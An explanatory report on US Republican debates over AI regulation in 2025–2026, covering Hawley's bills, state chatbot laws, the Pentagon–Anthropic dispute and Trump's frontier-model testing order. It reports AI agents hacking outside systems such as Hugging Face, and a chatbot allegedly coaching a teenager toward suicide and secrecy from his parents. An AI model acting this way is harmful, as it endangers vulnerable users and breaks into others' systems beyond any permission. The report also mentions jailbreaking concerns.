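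In November, Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to use "floor preemption," under which the federal rules would replace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones alone. California could keep stricter rules than the federal ones, while states with no frontier laws would get the federal rules. Supporters of the original moratorium wanted a single light standard, but under Trahan's version companies would still face different rules in different states.

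## The populist and religious case for regulating AI

The Republicans who stopped the moratorium on state AI laws were defending the powers of the states, but many of them also want the law to restrain AI companies. They have five reasons: harm to children, job losses, the power of a few companies, the dignity of the human person, and the fear that AI will escape control. Josh Hawley has argued all five, but a voter can accept one and reject the others, and the five reasons support different laws.

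### Children and the regret over social media

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it. He killed himself in April 2025. His parents allege that the chatbot urged him to hide his distress from them and coached him toward his death. They testified that September to the Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs, as did Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died after growing attached to a chatbot that played a fictional character. Hawley (2026) wrote in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* that AI is most dangerous in a child's bedroom. He blames the business model, citing a leaked document in which Meta allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with minors, and concludes that companies will not change "unless the law forces them to."

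A few deaths cannot show how often chatbots cause harm, because hundreds of millions of people use them and troubled teenagers may be especially likely to confide in one. Hawley himself says that AI did not cause the rise in sadness among adolescents. The Meta document is better evidence for his argument because it records a company's decision rather than an unforeseen fault.

Republicans who regret Section 230 see the same thing happening with AI. By the time parents complained about social media, the companies were rich enough to defend their legal immunity. At a March 2026 hearing on the law's thirtieth anniversary, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked senators, "Will we repeat the mistakes of Section 230, or will we learn from them?" (*Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, 2026). These Republicans conclude that AI companies should be made liable early.

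In R Street Institute's *Maga vs AI*, Adam Thierer also pointed to less admirable motives. He said some Republicans were still angry that technology companies had banned Trump, and that a growing group of conservatives was "fundamentally suspicious of the benefits of technological innovation." Anger over the bans cannot fully explain Republican support for regulating technology, since most Senate Republicans had already voted to restrict online indecency in 1995.

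Republican state legislators have responded far more to chatbots that harm minors than to warnings about human extinction. They can meet the parents of children who were harmed, and they don't have to believe a forecast to act. They can also copy existing laws, such as the Texas age-verification requirement for pornography sites, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025. A single state can enforce such a rule, though it could not stop a worldwide race to build more capable models. The usual objection that regulation would make the United States fall behind China is also weak here, because few people think barring 14-year-olds from companion chatbots would have that effect.

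Angela Paxton, the Texas state senator who fought the moratorium, is a former teacher and school counselor. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, she told Woolf that she wanted Texas to keep regulating AI lightly, but that "we don't beta-test on our kids." A legislator with that view can vote for a chatbot law and still consider herself a free-market Republican.

### Work as a calling

Hawley made his fullest argument about work in June 2026, at a dinner held by American Compass, Oren Cass's think tank. First Things published a version of the speech as *The American Covenant’s Answer to AI*. He traced his view of work to the Puritans, who thought that every person has a calling, and to the union leaders who won the eight-hour day by insisting that "a man is not a machine." Hawley therefore rejects a universal basic income, which some technology executives propose as a remedy for mass unemployment.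 He argues that a monthly check cannot replace a calling and that paying a man to do nothing would deepen his problem.

Hawley wants the law to make AI assist workers without replacing them. He would give commercial drivers any technology that helps them but would not let it take over the driving. He would also give employees rights over the AI their companies use, and reserve some jobs for people, including dispensing medication, giving personal counsel and arguing in court.

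Hawley's evidence that AI is destroying jobs is thin. Nearly one in five American workers expects AI or automation to replace them, but that figure measures fear rather than actual job losses. He also cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will affect about 40 percent of jobs worldwide, which includes jobs that AI may make more productive. Reserving jobs for people also has a drawback he does not discuss. If automated trucks crash less often than human drivers, more people will die if the drivers are kept. He could answer that a country may put some value on work itself, but he would need to say how much.

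Steve Bannon makes an electoral argument for regulating AI. In *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, a report for the conservative Daily Signal, he told Mitchell (2026) that Trump was losing young people because AI was keeping them out of administrative, managerial and junior technical jobs in their twenties, when most people enter a profession.

The New Atlantis essay on technology investors and social conservatives describes an exchange with a prominent Silicon Valley investor who promised that AI would bring a flood of small businesses. When the writer asked what kind, the investor said he meant companies that use AI to replace call centers. The essay argues that a single mother who loses a call-center job cannot wait for an income program that may arrive around 2040.

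### Who decides

In Festus, Missouri, south of St. Louis, hundreds of people gathered this year to question a planned $6 billion data center. The council approved it, and voters soon removed every incumbent up for reelection. Hawley tells this story because he thinks the people who bear the burdens of a data center should decide whether it is built. He would bar companies from building more data centers until they agree to supply their own power and protect household electricity rates and local water.

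In his June speech, Hawley compared AI executives to the Progressive writers of a century ago who wanted experts to run a complex economy for everyone else. He called the executives' claim to govern AI "the administrative state, now venture-backed." The phrase applies a conservative complaint about federal agencies to private companies. At a rally in September, Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs."

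Free-market Republicans can point out that Hawley's remedy also relies on experts, since federal officials would have to test the models. But voters can replace the president who appoints those officials, and Congress can change their instructions, while neither has such control over a company's board.

### The human person

Many religious conservatives object to AI because of what its builders believe about human beings. At the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley attacked transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits. He said that it "rejects the common man's worth," according to his office's *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025). The religious premise is that God made people in his image, so their worth does not depend on how capable they are. A machine that outperforms people does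 not reduce their worth, but a society that ranks people by their output might treat them as though it did. In June, Hawley cited Pope Leo's recent encyclical, which warned against building a new Tower of Babel.

The New Atlantis makes a similar argument without scripture. It borrows the economist Thomas Sowell's idea of a "constrained vision," in which each person has one finite body and life and belongs to a particular family and place. These limits give skill and advice their value. AI weakens the reasons to master a craft or listen to an elder, and its promoters count that as progress.

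Michael Toscano directs the technology program at the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. He told Mitchell that technology companies treat AI as fragile and in need of protection, when it is family life and children's well-being that are fragile. He added, "Silicon Valley should not be charged with asking philosophical, religious, or moral questions." He asked for a working group of federal agencies on technology and the family, and a council where religious Americans could advise Michael Kratsios, the White House science director.

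These proposals give religious people a voice but leave open what the rules should be, and believers disagree about that. Joe Allen, who worked on Bannon's podcast *War Room*, told Woolf that building AI was "among the most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could undertake. A group of Christian ministers, by contrast, wrote to the White House in May 2025 that they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate, but responsibly.

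### Fear of losing control

Until 2026, the populists said less about losing control of AI than about its effects on children and jobs. That changed after companies disclosed that their AI agents had hacked outside systems. In one case, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Hawley opened an investigation (Washington Examiner, *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*). Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do to the country's computer systems (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

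This strand is closest to what AI safety researchers have long argued. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers also causes the tangible, immediate harm that Thierer's test for precaution requires. Human extinction remains a forecast, and the hacking incidents are only indirect evidence for it.

### What the federal bills would require

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in September 2025 on the premise that AI is advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains." The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Developers would have to take part and provide what the department requested, which could include a model's weights. A company that refused could not deploy its model and would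 face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, described this as a requirement to get the department's approval. The bill is less clear, since it makes deployment depend on taking part in the program but does not say that a model must pass. It would also have the department propose permanent rules to Congress, with nationalization among the options. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, which is true of the testing but not of the nationalization it could lead to.

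The department would look for "adverse AI incidents," which include loss of control, a foreign adversary's use of a model as a weapon, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets," as quoted in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). This list brings several of the populists' concerns into one bill, but laboratory tests cannot cover all of them. Testers can check whether a model will help someone hack a bank, but not how it will affect wages.

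On September 29, 2026, Hawley argued in The Washington Post that, for national security, frontier models should have to be tested before release. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported on the article and said that "at least one Republican" supported such a requirement. Two weeks earlier, Hawley had told reporters that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "firm it up." A national security argument was more likely to persuade his colleagues than one about jobs.

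Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their other main bill, the GUARD Act, in October 2025. That version would require chatbot companies to verify every user's age, keep AI companions away from minors, and have chatbots regularly tell users that they are not human. Companies whose chatbots solicit children sexually or encourage them to harm themselves would face criminal penalties. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0 in April 2026.

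Hawley has also proposed two liability bills with Democrats. The AI LEAD Act, with Dick Durbin of Illinois, would classify AI systems as products, so that people could sue over a harmful chatbot as they can over a defective toy. A later bill, with Chris Murphy of Connecticut, would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). At a hearing Hawley held on September 30, the law professor Paul Ohm warned that hacking laws, which Congress wrote with human criminals in mind, often require proof of intent. Ohm recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm even if it took care.

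Marsha Blackburn's proposal, which she calls the Trump America AI Act, is the broadest. She told Mitchell that Trump had asked her to introduce it. It would create a single federal rulebook to protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities." Developers would have a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users, artists could stop AI copies of their voices, auditors would check models for political bias, and companies would report jobs lost to AI. Blackburn argues that "every industrial sector has regulation" except the virtual one. With the bill, she is trying to meet her own condition for overriding state laws. Because it covers so much, almost every interest group can find something in it to oppose.

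### Texas, Utah and Florida

Republican states have mostly passed narrow laws. Texas legislators began with a bill like Colorado's, which would have imposed duties on businesses that use AI in important decisions. The law Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 instead forbids only certain deliberate acts, such as building a system to encourage self-harm. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and a company has 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty. A developer whose chatbot accidentally harms a child has probably not broken this law, so the law would do little about a case like Raine's.

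A 2025 Utah law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and bars their operators from selling what users tell the chatbots about their health. Doug Fiefia's broader 2026 bill failed in the state, which suggests that combining rules on catastrophic risk with child protection is not always enough to get them through a Republican legislature.

Ron DeSantis proposed an AI "bill of rights" for Florida in December 2025. It would let parents see and limit their children's conversations with chatbots, require companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, and bar insurers from relying on AI alone to deny a claim. He also wanted to let local governments refuse data centers. The Florida Senate passed a version in the 2026 regular session, but the state House, also Republican, let it die. Days after Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI, DeSantis called federal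 preemption "bad policy" and "even worse politics," according to the Institute for Family Studies' *A GOP revolt over AI is taking shape* (2026). Such a lawsuit needs no new statute, which makes it attractive to DeSantis after the House let his bill die.

### Allies on the left and in AI safety

In January 2026 about 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel at the invitation of AI safety advocates. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) reports that church leaders and conservative academics sat beside union representatives and people who had tried to draft Bernie Sanders to run for president, and that none of them had known who else was coming. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has warned of AI catastrophe for a decade, published the resulting Pro-Human AI Declaration in March. The signers, including Bannon, agreed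 on keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting human experience and liberty, and holding companies accountable.

On September 15 the institute held a Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington, where Sanders and Bannon spoke to several hundred people. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party. These positions are hard to combine because a treaty requires some cooperation with the government Bannon wants to cut off. Bannon also thought Congress would be too slow and that "this is going to have to be executive action," according to Stan (2026) in *Hit the brakes*. Executive action would depend on Trump, who had called the danger of AI destroying humanity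 a hoax the day before.

The next day the Institute for Family Studies joined AI safety groups and progressive organizations such as Public Citizen in a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They asked for government-set standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They also wrote that advanced AI poses "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks," a claim that a conservative family group would have been unlikely to endorse a few years earlier.

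The allies can agree on audits more easily than on what an auditor should look for. Blackburn wants to find bias against conservatives, while many progressives are looking for discrimination against minorities. Many conservatives also suspect that a federal safety office would become a censor. The two sides would also disagree about what a chatbot may tell a pregnant teenager about abortion. The New Atlantis counts wider access to abortion pills among the ways the administration failed social conservatives, while most progressives support that access.

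Republicans disagree with one another about unions more than Hawley disagrees with the left. He spoke at the Teamsters' convention in June 2026, a week after the House passed his bill to stop employers from dragging out talks over a first contract, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026). Free-market Republicans have opposed union power for generations, and they see a proposal to give workers a say over AI as another way to increase it.

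### Replies from the free market and the tech right

Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute considers Hawley's worries legitimate but rejects his "government-first conclusions," according to Morning Answer Chicago's *Senator Hawley’s AI Concerns Are Legitimate But His Government-First Conclusions Are Wrong*. Free-market Republicans prefer to rely on existing law. Reason observed that the lawsuits by Raine's and Garcia's parents could settle whether AI companies owe their users a duty of care, which would make a new statute less necessary. Free-market Republicans also object to age checks because adults would have to identify themselves too, and thieves could steal the identity documents that companies collect.

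Hawley's liability bills are closer than his testing bill to the tradition of Thierer, whose main alternative to advance permission was to let injured people sue. The AI LEAD Act would let them do so. As with California's SB 1047, it is harder to decide who should be liable when someone other than the developer has altered an open model.

The tech right also argues that technology can help families. Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in February 2025 that it could help parents work from home, make education cheaper and give every child a patient tutor. She saw the state as a greater threat to families than technology companies. Her argument is a reasonable answer to parents who want more control over schooling, but it does not address children's secret use of chatbots.

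Republicans in Congress more often reply that regulation would help China. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa both made this argument at Hawley's September hearing, though Ernst also acknowledged "fears" about AI. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, said that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His argument is unlikely to persuade people who think the companies misled the public about children. Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania took a middle position in July, when he paired protecting children and supporting workers with building AI infrastructure faster.

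### How many votes

Tim Estes, who runs a company that makes the internet safer for children, told Mitchell that the populist, pro-family and national security groups make up "80% plus" of Trump's base. He offered no data, and the populists have had much less success in Congress than that share would suggest. They have won when they needed only to block a measure. In 2025, the votes of four Republican senators and the Democrats were enough to defeat the moratorium. In the House, the populists lost one of their best-known members in January 2026, when Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had called the moratorium "a violation of state rights," left Congress.

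A bill also needs the support of the leaders who decide what reaches the floor. By June 2026 the GUARD Act still had no floor vote despite unanimous committee approval, and Hawley blamed pressure from technology companies. His testing bill went to the commerce committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, and a year later Hawley and Blumenthal were still writing letters asking for a vote. Of the three Republicans who questioned witnesses alongside Hawley in September, only Ashley Moody of Florida showed much interest in legislation, asking about incident reporting, AI fraud and harm to children.

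## From deregulation towards testing of frontier models, spring and summer 2026

While Hawley's testing bill sat in committee, the Trump administration began doing some of what he wanted without a statute. In May 2026, sixteen months after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, his aides were drafting an order to let the government examine the most capable models before their public release. Trump signed a version of it on June 2. Participation is voluntary, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which gave developers reason to question how freely they can refuse.

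### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26.

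Hegseth formally determined on March 3 that using Claude in Pentagon systems posed a "significant supply chain risk," although the Pentagon could simply have ended the contract. Three days later, his chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Defense contractors may not use Claude for Pentagon work either.

Hegseth's side can argue that Congress and the president decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier that adds its own limits takes part of that decision away from officials voters can remove. It can also argue that a commander cannot plan operations around software that might refuse a lawful order. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic would alter Claude to block uses the department considered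 authorized.

Anthropic feared that the military would use its models for mass surveillance or in autonomous armed drones. Its supporters can argue that a seller may decide what to sell, and that a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. The Pentagon had an alternative in OpenAI, which signed a contract to supply AI for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

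Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful. She found no meaningful threat to national security and called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws, but the judges also disagreed about the facts. The Washington majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

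The Pentagon's action is hard to reconcile with the administration's general opposition to regulation. A free-market Republican can accept the Pentagon's refusal to buy a product on terms it dislikes, but labeling an American company a security risk also restricts the tools that contractors may use. Penalizing a developer for keeping two of its own limits discourages developers from setting them. The administration's policy depended on such limits because, after Trump ended mandatory reporting, they were often the main protection against dangerous uses of a model.

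### Sacks leaves and Mythos arrives

David Sacks stopped being Trump's AI adviser in late March 2026. He said he had used up the 130 nonconsecutive days allowed to him as a special government employee (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). Newser's *White House AI, Crypto Czar Says His Time Is Up* (2026) noted that he had spoken out on the Iran war a few weeks earlier, but the legal limit is enough to explain the date. Trump did not break with him, and Sacks became co-chair, with Michael Kratsios, of the president's council of science and technology advisers.

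In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to find and exploit flaws in software. A bank could use such a model to find and fix its own weaknesses, but a criminal could use it to break in first. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos only to the government and a small group of technology and financial companies, in a program called Project Glasswing.

*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) described what followed as "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for one model. The White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. It paid less attention to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

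By then the government had banned its agencies from using Anthropic's products, and the White House was looking for ways around the ban so that they could use Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Officials could distrust Anthropic and still want its model to check government networks for flaws, but the dispute hurt the government more as its need for Mythos grew.

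On May 4 The New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order on reviewing models before release. AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) called this a sharp reversal. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block them, according to a passage from the Times report in Slashdot's *White House Considers Vetting AI Models Before They Are Released* (2026). They were also interested in whether the models' hacking abilities could help the Pentagon and intelligence agencies.

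### CAISI's tests and the fight over who should run them

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, was already examining models before release. On May 5 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators can then measure what a model can do rather than how reliably it refuses.

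The same day, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the president had no authority to make frontier-model testing compulsory and should build on CAISI's voluntary agreements instead. Dean Ball, a sympathetic former administration official, had been the main drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan.

But the intelligence agencies wanted to take over the testing. Kahn reported that CAISI's staff did not necessarily have the security agencies' hacking expertise or access to the classified information needed to judge a threat. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading much of the response to Mythos, which puzzled people in the industry who did not think the Treasury had expertise in software flaws.

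Trump's advisers also disagreed about how strict to be, and a Politico report summarized by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described three camps. Sacks favored leaving developers alone. Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos because foreign adversaries might turn them into weapons. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wanted companies to voluntarily give the government an early look at their models. Hegseth was also fighting Anthropic over its restrictions, but a security hawk can consistently want the American military to use the best AI freely and everyone else to have less of it.

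Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, went further in public and compared the coming system to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Wiles rebuked him on social media, writing that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers." She then worked to get the voluntary order signed, so she was presumably objecting to licensing rather than to review itself.

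### The order that Trump postponed

By the third week of May, officials had drafted a plan under which a developer could ask the government whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model" and, if it did, let security agencies test it for up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the plan. The White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on May 21, then canceled it about three hours before it was due to start, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

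Sacks had called Trump that morning. He had attended briefings on the order earlier in the week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models, also spoke to Trump, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks's call came amid complaints from some technology companies, according to *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead." The objectors had allies on the National Economic Council and in Vance's office, according to Semafor.

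Sacks argued that a voluntary review would become a licensing system in practice and slow down releases, presumably because few companies would dare to skip it. He also feared that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Free-market Republicans had made the same objection to Biden's reporting rule, and AEI added that formal vetting tends to become a barrier that protects established firms. AEI preferred standards that practitioners develop through experience.

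The length of the review was a practical problem. Frazier and Rozenshtein cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, a 90-day review would leave the government with about six models to test at any time, and a 30-day review with two. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that a developer that took part would release its model later than one that did not, but they still thought the order was worthwhile. Without it, they argued, officials would deal with each dangerous model through private negotiation and would probably impose something much harsher after a serious attack.

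### Executive Order 14409

Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the order within days. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the White House that it could not delay forever because their models kept getting more powerful. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, Trump approved a revised text on the night of June 1 in a meeting that Sacks joined by phone. He signed it the next day.

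Much of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), concerns the government's own defenses, including a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. In the section on frontier models, Trump gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models are "covered." Agencies had the same deadline to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to covered models and work with it to choose "trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get early access.

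The text allows access up to 30 days before a developer releases the model to "other trusted partners," and public release could come later. WIRED instead described the access period as 30 days before public release.

Companies may refuse to take part, and Trump set no penalty for refusing. He wrote that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Just Security argued that he could not lawfully have created such a requirement because he invoked no statute that would allow it.

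Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks with the shorter window and the voluntary framework, and credited him and a National Economic Council official with the sentence ruling out licenses. The leaked May draft was already voluntary and already contained that sentence, though Sacks may have won some of these points earlier in the negotiations. WIRED reported that little of substance had changed since then apart from the cut in the window from 90 days to 30.

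### Export controls on two models

On June 12 the Commerce Department used a power that the order does not mention. Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which the department can use under export law to tell a specific company that it needs a license for a particular item. The letter covered access to Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by any foreign person worldwide, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, so the restriction also applied to Anthropic's own noncitizen employees. The company said it had no choice but to switch both models off for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported.

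Amazon executives and NSA reviewers had warned that users might trick the models into ignoring their safeguards, known as jailbreaking, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The department later allowed selected partners access and withdrew the license requirement on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports the company's view that a statute should set out this power, with a fair and open procedure based on technical evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* noted at the time that the government had not published the letter.

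On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news," and the company said such a process should not become "the long-term default," according to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy. The administration approved a general release about twelve days later.

Both delays were shorter than the 30 days in the order, so little time was lost. The uncertainty was a bigger problem. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball wrote that the order had turned out to be an involuntary licensing system, and that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed," including the administration. A company can plan for a known test, but Anthropic had to withdraw models that people were already using.

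Sacks was therefore partly right to predict that voluntary review would become licensing. However, Lutnick's authority came from export law, so stopping the June order would not have protected developers from him.

### A framework nobody can read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline but would not say what was in it or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that it was still unpublished, as did Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) on October 13. In June, officials had also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited The Wall Street Journal.

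There is good reason to keep the hacking benchmark secret, because it could show attackers which abilities matter most and developers could train their models to pass it. That reason does not apply to how long a review lasts, how partners qualify, or how a company can appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers worried that the largest firms were shaping rules that would favor closed models, and a source said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders learn nothing from a hidden evaluation about what went wrong with a model.

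Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, thought the government might have been right to restrict Mythos but did not trust a president with the power to do so in secret. He gave the example of an administration that lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election and keeps it from the Democrats, though he had no evidence that anyone had done this. Republicans who worry about what a Democratic president could do with the same powers have just as much reason to want published rules.

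### Comparison with Biden's order

Biden's order and Trump's differ less in their purpose than in their methods.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 | Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | No statute that could compel review | Export control law |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those above a secret threshold for hacking ability | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
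| Who tests | Developers, who must report the results | Government agencies, if the developer agrees | NSA reviewers and Amazon executives raised the concerns |
| If a model fails | No power to block it | No power to block it | No foreign access without a license |

Biden required companies to report their own test results, while Trump asked them to let the government run tests. When a developer cooperates, officials learn more by testing the model themselves than they would have from the company summaries Biden required. But the June order imposes no obligations on developers that refuse.

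Trump's threshold suits recent models better because it is based on what a model can do. Biden's reporting rule was based on computing power, and some frontier models of 2026 used too little to trigger it.

The June threshold, however, covers only cyberattacks. It excludes a model that is excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking, and one that evades its operators' control without unusual hacking skills. Biden's definition included both dangers. CAISI still tests for biological and chemical weapons under its agreements with developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), which partly closes the gap for those that have signed one.

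The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with the administration's work "hand-in-hand" with industry. This is a fair description of the June order but not of the June 12 letter, which did more to a released model than anything Biden's order allowed.

### Why the administration changed course

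Mythos best explains the shift. The White House began discussing an order within weeks of the model's announcement, and the order's benchmark measures hacking, the ability that made Mythos alarming. Officials could also see the flaws Mythos had found in real software instead of relying on a forecast. Mythos made senior officials treat testing as urgent, but plans for it already existed. One of Axios's sources said a framework for testing models used by governments was being developed before Mythos appeared, and under the 2025 Action Plan, CAISI was already supposed to test frontier models for cyber risks.

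Sacks left before Mythos, so the timing is also consistent with a change of staff causing the shift. His departure probably made drafting easier, because officials could negotiate for weeks without their main opponent present. But two months after leaving, he stopped the signing with a phone call, and the final text was close to what he could accept. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that people who want faster AI development still dominated the administration. The order's main supporters, Wiles and Bessent, had served since January 2025 without pushing for anything similar, so a change of staff doesn't explain their change of priorities.

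The evidence that election politics drove the shift towards testing is mixed. Days before the canceled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked the president to require testing and approval of powerful models. The Future of Life Institute, which favors such rules, published a poll in which 79 percent of Republican voters supported testing before release. If Trump had mainly wanted to please these voters, he would have had little reason to cancel the ceremony, sign a weaker text without a ceremony, and keep the framework secret through the fall campaign. The Times's sources described a different political motive, the fear that voters would blame the White House for a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack. That fear depended on models plausibly being able to help someone carry out such an attack.

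## The September 2026 accord and the last months of the Republican Congress

In August 2026 the administration finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models and kept it secret. Congress had not yet passed a law on the subject. In September the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson chose to let the companies police themselves, and six companies signed a one-page promise to do so on September 29. Five weeks later, Republicans lost both houses of Congress.

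### Warnings from inside the industry

OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents hacked other companies' systems, most notoriously Hugging Face's. In the second week of September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said he had resigned partly because AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, according to a Reuters story that Ya Libnan reprinted as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reported that he feared the race to build self-improving models. Leaders of some of the largest companies then called for a slower pace, and on September 14 AI-related shares fell worldwide.

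There are reasons to discount such warnings, since calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and a slowdown would suit whichever developer is ahead. But the warnings also hurt the companies, whose investors lost money and whose disclosures invited lawsuits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) describes a class action accusing OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law in the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the agents acted on their own.

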